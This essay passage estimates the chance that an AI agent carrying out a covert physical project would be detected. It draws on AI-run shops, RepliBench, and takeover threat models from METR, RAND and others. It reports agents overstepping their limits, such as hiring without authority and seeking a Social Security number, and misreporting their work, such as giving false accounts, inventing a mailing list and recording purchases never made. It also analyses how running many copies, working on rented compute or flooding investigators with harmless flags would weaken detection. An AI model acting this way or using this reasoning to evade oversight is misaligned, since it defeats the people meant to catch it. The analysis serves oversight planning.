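It would be unwise to assume that AI agents can't manage a long project. Andon Labs lets agents run small businesses to see what goes wrong. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company called its agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses alone, because they were poor at long-term planning and put pleasing customers ahead of profit. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 the company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, doubted that humans could do much better than the agent running its vending machine. Petersson has an interest in saying so, but his company's agents had by then moved on to running a shop and a café.

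The vending machine was part of an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which its model Claude ran a small office shop under the name Claudius. The first version lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and machines in three cities, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius found suppliers and set prices, but a human had to approve every purchase.

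Claudius was also ready to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. It also began negotiating a security job with an employee at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. People noticed both mistakes quickly, but they were colleagues who enjoyed testing the agent and could read its messages. These cases are weak evidence for a high *a*, because an outside supplier would have seen only an order for onions.

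SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that an agent called Luna chose the stock and hired two people for the San Francisco shop, while the founders signed the lease and helped with permits. The OECD incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

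Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, obtained permits, found suppliers and recruited staff (Euronews, 2026). Its orders were often strange. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and 6,000 napkins. The baristas displayed the oddest items on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". When Mona made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several e-mails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order.

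The staff knew the kitchen and saw at once that something was wrong with these orders, but the orders were all harmless. Mistakes like these could make detection harder. If agents commonly buy things that make no sense, a seller who receives a strange order from one will reasonably assume it is a mistake. Officials may do the same. When Mona applied to the police for permission to put seats outside the café, it enclosed its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision.

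Agents also still have trouble handling many tasks at once. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for attendees, and tried to make it fail. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter of approval. But when it received dozens of requests at once, it lost several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. In a project with 100 contacts, errors like these would cause delays and add contacts, because each correction needs another order or message.

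AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers and a shared chat room. In 2025 its agents set out to hold an event for 100 people. After 26 days, 23 people met in a San Francisco park to hear a story the agents had written, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. The agents sent eight e-mails to venues in that time. One agent invented a budget and a mailing list of 93 people, and the agents spent four days looking for the list.

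A year later, newer agents planned an event in five days and had a paid venue by the first afternoon. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, which includes an AI-written summary that may contain errors. The comparison exaggerates the agents' progress because an experienced organiser, Larissa Schiavo, helped the second group from the start. Schiavo signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the evening on site.

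None of these agents was trying to hide, and each had a person or company to sign documents and pay bills, so the experiments can't measure how often strangers would report a secret project. They are better evidence that an agent can now make many contacts over several months, and that the people working closely with it notice its mistakes.

### What hired people might notice

Felix Johnson, one of the two people Luna hired for the San Francisco shop, found the job on an ordinary recruitment site. He told NBC News that he was "a bit wary" because he associated such adverts with AI scams, but he took the job after the interview impressed him. The job was genuine, so he had nothing to report, but his case shows that a worker can have doubts and carry on. The share of workers who feel uneasy will therefore be higher than *a*.

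How much a worker can notice depends on the job, and someone who carries a box across town learns very little. Schiavo volunteered at the first AI Village event after answering a request on Twitter. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes going to the park without confirmation that the event was happening, and receiving the slides and posters from the agents less than half an hour before it began. At the second event, Schiavo knew the purpose, the place, the budget and most of the purchases. A helper who knows that much could expose an entire project with one telephone call.

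RentAHuman, the marketplace where Mehta and Deshkumar collected their adverts, opened on 1 February 2026. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reported that it had nearly 600,000 registered workers. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites WIRED figures of more than 518,000 workers and just over 11,000 tasks by mid-February, or about 47 workers per task. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who tried it and earned nothing.

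With so many people looking for work, each advert probably has many readers, any of whom could flag it. But the tasks include counting pigeons and playing exhibition badminton, so an odd request doesn't stand out. Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse among the adverts, including identity impersonation, and two people who labelled them separately mostly agreed on which were abusive. Readers could therefore recognise some harmful tasks from the text alone, but not a task that is harmful only as part of a larger plan.

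### Identity checks and payment systems

Banks, employers and company registries often want proof that they are dealing with a real, identifiable person. An AI agent called Octavius Fabrius ran into this requirement in 2026. Its creator, Dan Botero, an engineer at a firm that works on ways for agents to prove their identity, had suggested that it apply for a government job. The agent applied for 278 jobs in one week, including kinds nobody had told it to seek. It also tried to set up a company, but needed a Social Security number. Botero told Axios that it asked for his and he refused (*Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs*, 2026).

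The identity check stopped the agent without exposing it. Only Botero learned of the attempt in a way that would have let him act, because the agent had to come to him. A refusal raises *a* only if someone reports it, as with the blocked sales in the medicine register.

*RepliBench*, a benchmark from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet and stay there, including obtaining money and computing power and passing an identity check. It has 20 families of tasks and uses simulated banks and cloud providers where possible. Of the seven leading models tested, the best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine. All seven models failed the identity check completely.

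Succeeding once in ten tries is a generous standard for a project that has to stay unnoticed. A model that succeeds on only 6.7% of tries has about a 50% chance of meeting it (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50%). That model would need about 15 tries on average to succeed once, and each failure with a real bank could leave a trace. However, some models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, so the scores may understate what they could do.

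The failures on the identity check are also out of date. The institute expected rapid improvement as models became better at producing images. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that two newer models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, though the institute thought a real attempt was still unlikely to succeed. An estimate for late 2026 shouldn't rely on an agent failing these checks, and it is safer to treat each one as a chance for somebody to raise a concern.

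Payment systems designed for agents could make agents' purchases easier to recognise. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register before they can pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, creates a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. If that record lists the goods, whoever holds it knows more about the purchase than a bank usually does.

Labels like these could also help with the base rate. Agents with no identifiable owner are unusual, so their purchases are a much smaller group to search than all purchases. But the labels cover only payments made through these systems, and they don't raise *a* unless someone looks for labels with no owner.

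### North Korea's remote workers

The closest human parallel to an AI agent is North Korea's remote IT workers. They take jobs with foreign companies under other people's names and send their wages home. Their employers deal with them only online, and they depend on paid local helpers for any physical task.

In one of the US Department of Justice's largest cases over these workers, a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. From October 2020 to October 2023, the scheme defrauded 309 American businesses, used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman received the employers' laptops at her home, where the FBI found more than 90 of them. Another scheme, which the department disclosed in June 2025, ran from 2021 to October 2024 and reached more than 100 companies.

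Many employers dealt with these workers for months or years without the whole scheme coming to light. American agencies published a detailed warning about the practice in May 2022, but the Chapman scheme continued for another 17 months. If the average time to exposure were three years and the hazard rate were constant, a one-year project would have a 28% chance of exposure. That estimate may be too high, because undiscovered schemes don't appear in court records.

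The number of employers gives another rough check. One exposure in 309 jobs is about 0.3% per job. This is towards the top of the earlier range for hires, 0.001% to 0.75% when *s* is 50%. Counting each job's deliveries and wage payments as separate contacts would make the rate per contact much lower.

The parallel is imperfect in both directions. An employer who discovers a false identity may simply dismiss the worker, and this kind of fraud is less alarming than a purchase of dangerous goods, so *f* was probably lower than it would be for a physical project. The North Korean workers also had a state behind them and could share what they learned. But investigators found most of the physical evidence in helpers' homes, and by mid-2025 they had searched 29 known or suspected sites of this kind in 16 states. A few addresses connected records that were scattered among hundreds of companies, and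 an agent that needs storage or a workplace would have the same weakness.

### Companies that host the models

Most agents run on a model that a company hosts on its own computers. Whenever an agent writes to a seller or plans a purchase, the text passes through those computers, so the company can see purchases, payments and hires together. This could be the most effective way to combine evidence about an agent's project, because nobody has to match names across databases.

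Hosts already look for misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The company noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts and informed the authorities, but by then a small number of the break-ins had succeeded. The case shows that a host can detect a complicated operation from its own records, though perhaps too late for some of the victims.

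An order for ordinary equipment doesn't look suspicious in the text the way hacking does, so a company hosting an AI model may have the complete record and still see nothing alarming. The host also can't watch models outside its own service, and the agent in the opening scenario is running outside anyone's control, perhaps as a copy on rented computers. The firm renting out those computers would know who the customer was and how much computing they used, but usually not what the agent was writing.

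### Many copies at once

One AI model can run as many copies, which tend to behave alike. When Anthropic gave its agent Claudius a manager built on the same model, it found that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots. This similarity can make detection easier. If ten copies write their adverts or handle suppliers in the same way, an investigator who uncovers one can search for the other nine.

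Suppose ten copies each run a separate project with a 14% chance of detection in time, as in the running example. The chance that the authorities find at least one is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or 78%. If the copies share no common pattern, the chance of finding all ten is practically zero. If they share one, the first discovery might lead to the rest, as long as the pattern is specific and investigators have enough time. The company that gave Octavius Fabrius a trial assignment complained that its writing was "too AI obvious", but so is a great deal of harmless text, so that trait is not very specific.

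Copies can also overload the investigators who read flags. A thousand agents as busy as Octavius Fabrius would send 278,000 job applications a week. In the earlier example with 100 million buyers, investigators had time for 5% of the flags. If odd orders from harmless agents doubled the number of flags, *f* would fall from 0.05 to 0.025, unless the authorities' sorting software made up the difference. Ordinary businesses that use careless agents could cause this overload on their own.

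### How exposed an agent would be

Writers who have considered an AI system's chances of staying hidden disagree mainly about how many steps and how much help it would need. A computational physicist who writes as titotal thinks it would need many steps. *The bullseye framework* (2023), by titotal, argues that any plan to take over the world would include steps that nobody can calculate in advance, however intelligent the planner, so the AI would have to experiment. *titotal on AI risk scepticism*, a summary of the series that includes this essay, lists the results of experimenting as longer timelines, mistakes and "the potential for discovery".

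Experiments increase both the number of contacts and the length of the project. The effect on detection risk could be large if old records stay searchable, as in the stored-records example. titotal also expected early systems to have serious flaws outside the tasks they were built for. The eggs and the lost orders fit that prediction, but Andon Labs' agents improved within a year, which is a reason not to rely on it.

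A commenter on the article objected that titotal had argued against many particular scenarios without offering one in which humanity survives in the long term. For an official, the practical concern is that stopping one project doesn't stop the next. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being detected in time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through is 65%. titotal answers that failed attempts would act as warning shots, leading people to monitor AI more closely and making them more likely to stop the next attempt. That depends on whether people learn from the first attempt, which the Norwegian and Japanese cases give some reason to doubt.

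RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate, and concluded that using any of them to cause extinction would be immensely difficult, though it couldn't rule this out. Among other things, an AI system would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed. But extinction is much harder to cause than mass harm, so a smaller plan might need less help and less time.

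*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a proposal by RAND researchers to make such obstacles larger on purpose, by securing systems so well that even a superintelligent agent would have to use riskier methods, such as persuading people, with a significant chance of failure or detection. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than lesser ones, but warns that some could unfold faster than people can make decisions. A physical project can't move that fast while it waits for deliveries.

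In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents earning money, buying computing power and multiplying to a large population. Experts it consulted thought that competent agents could probably hide most of their computing sites from the authorities. This is evidence against relying on the police to find the agent itself. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent's purchases would be noticed, because many people buy computing equipment, and a project with listed goods would attract more attention.

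Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity even though people can't foresee how, just as a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which moves it will make. In the book's story, an escaped AI earns money and gets people to work for it. If they are right, a list of suspicious purchases drawn up in advance would miss the ones that matter, and *a* would be close to zero.

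An agent's intelligence might help it choose a plan with fewer contacts or give a worker a convincing reason for a task, but it gives the agent less control over what that worker sees or whom the worker tells. The chess comparison is persuasive about contests between very unequal players, but it omits this limit because chess players can see the whole board and don't rely on strangers to make their moves. How much the limit matters depends on the plan, so estimating intelligence alone can't settle the disagreement.

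### The running example with an AI buyer

The table shows how the running example's total of 14% changes with a low and a high set of inputs for an AI buyer. All the inputs are judgements rather than measurements. The last column shows the total when one input moves between its low and high values and the others stay as they were.

| Input | Running example | Low | High | Total if only this input changes |
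|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contacts | 100 | 100 | 150 | 14% to 18% |
| *a*, chance of a flag | 5% | 2% | 8% | 9% to 19% |
| *f*, chance of follow-up | 4% | 2% | 10% | 10% to 26% |
| *s*, chance that follow-up is in time | 50% | 30% | 70% | 11% to 17% |
| *J*, chance that joined warnings expose it | 5% | 1% | 40% | 10% to 46% |
| **Total** | **14%** | **2%** | **74%** | |

The low set assumes a competent agent among many harmless ones. Sellers no longer question odd orders, which lowers *a*, and investigators have too many flags, which lowers *f*. The project takes about eight and a half months instead of a year. If the authorities still need six months to get from a flag to the project, *s* falls to 30%. No company can see the agent's messages, so *J* is 1%.

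In the high set, mistakes and reliance on human helpers raise the number of contacts to 150 and lengthen the project to 20 months, so *s* is 70%. Workers and identity checks produce more flags, and the authorities treat an agent without an owner as urgent. A host sees most of what the agent writes, or a developer has reported it missing, so *J* is 40%.

*J* matters most, partly because its range is the widest. Changing it alone to 40% raises the total in the low set from 2% to 41%, but the 40% is a guess based on only a few cases of host monitoring. If a host that could read everything had only a 10% chance of recognising the project, changing *J* alone would raise the running example's total to just 19%, and *f* would matter more. Before adjusting anything else, an official should therefore find out whether any company can see what the agent is doing, and whether that company has ever caught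 a planted project of ordinary-looking purchases.
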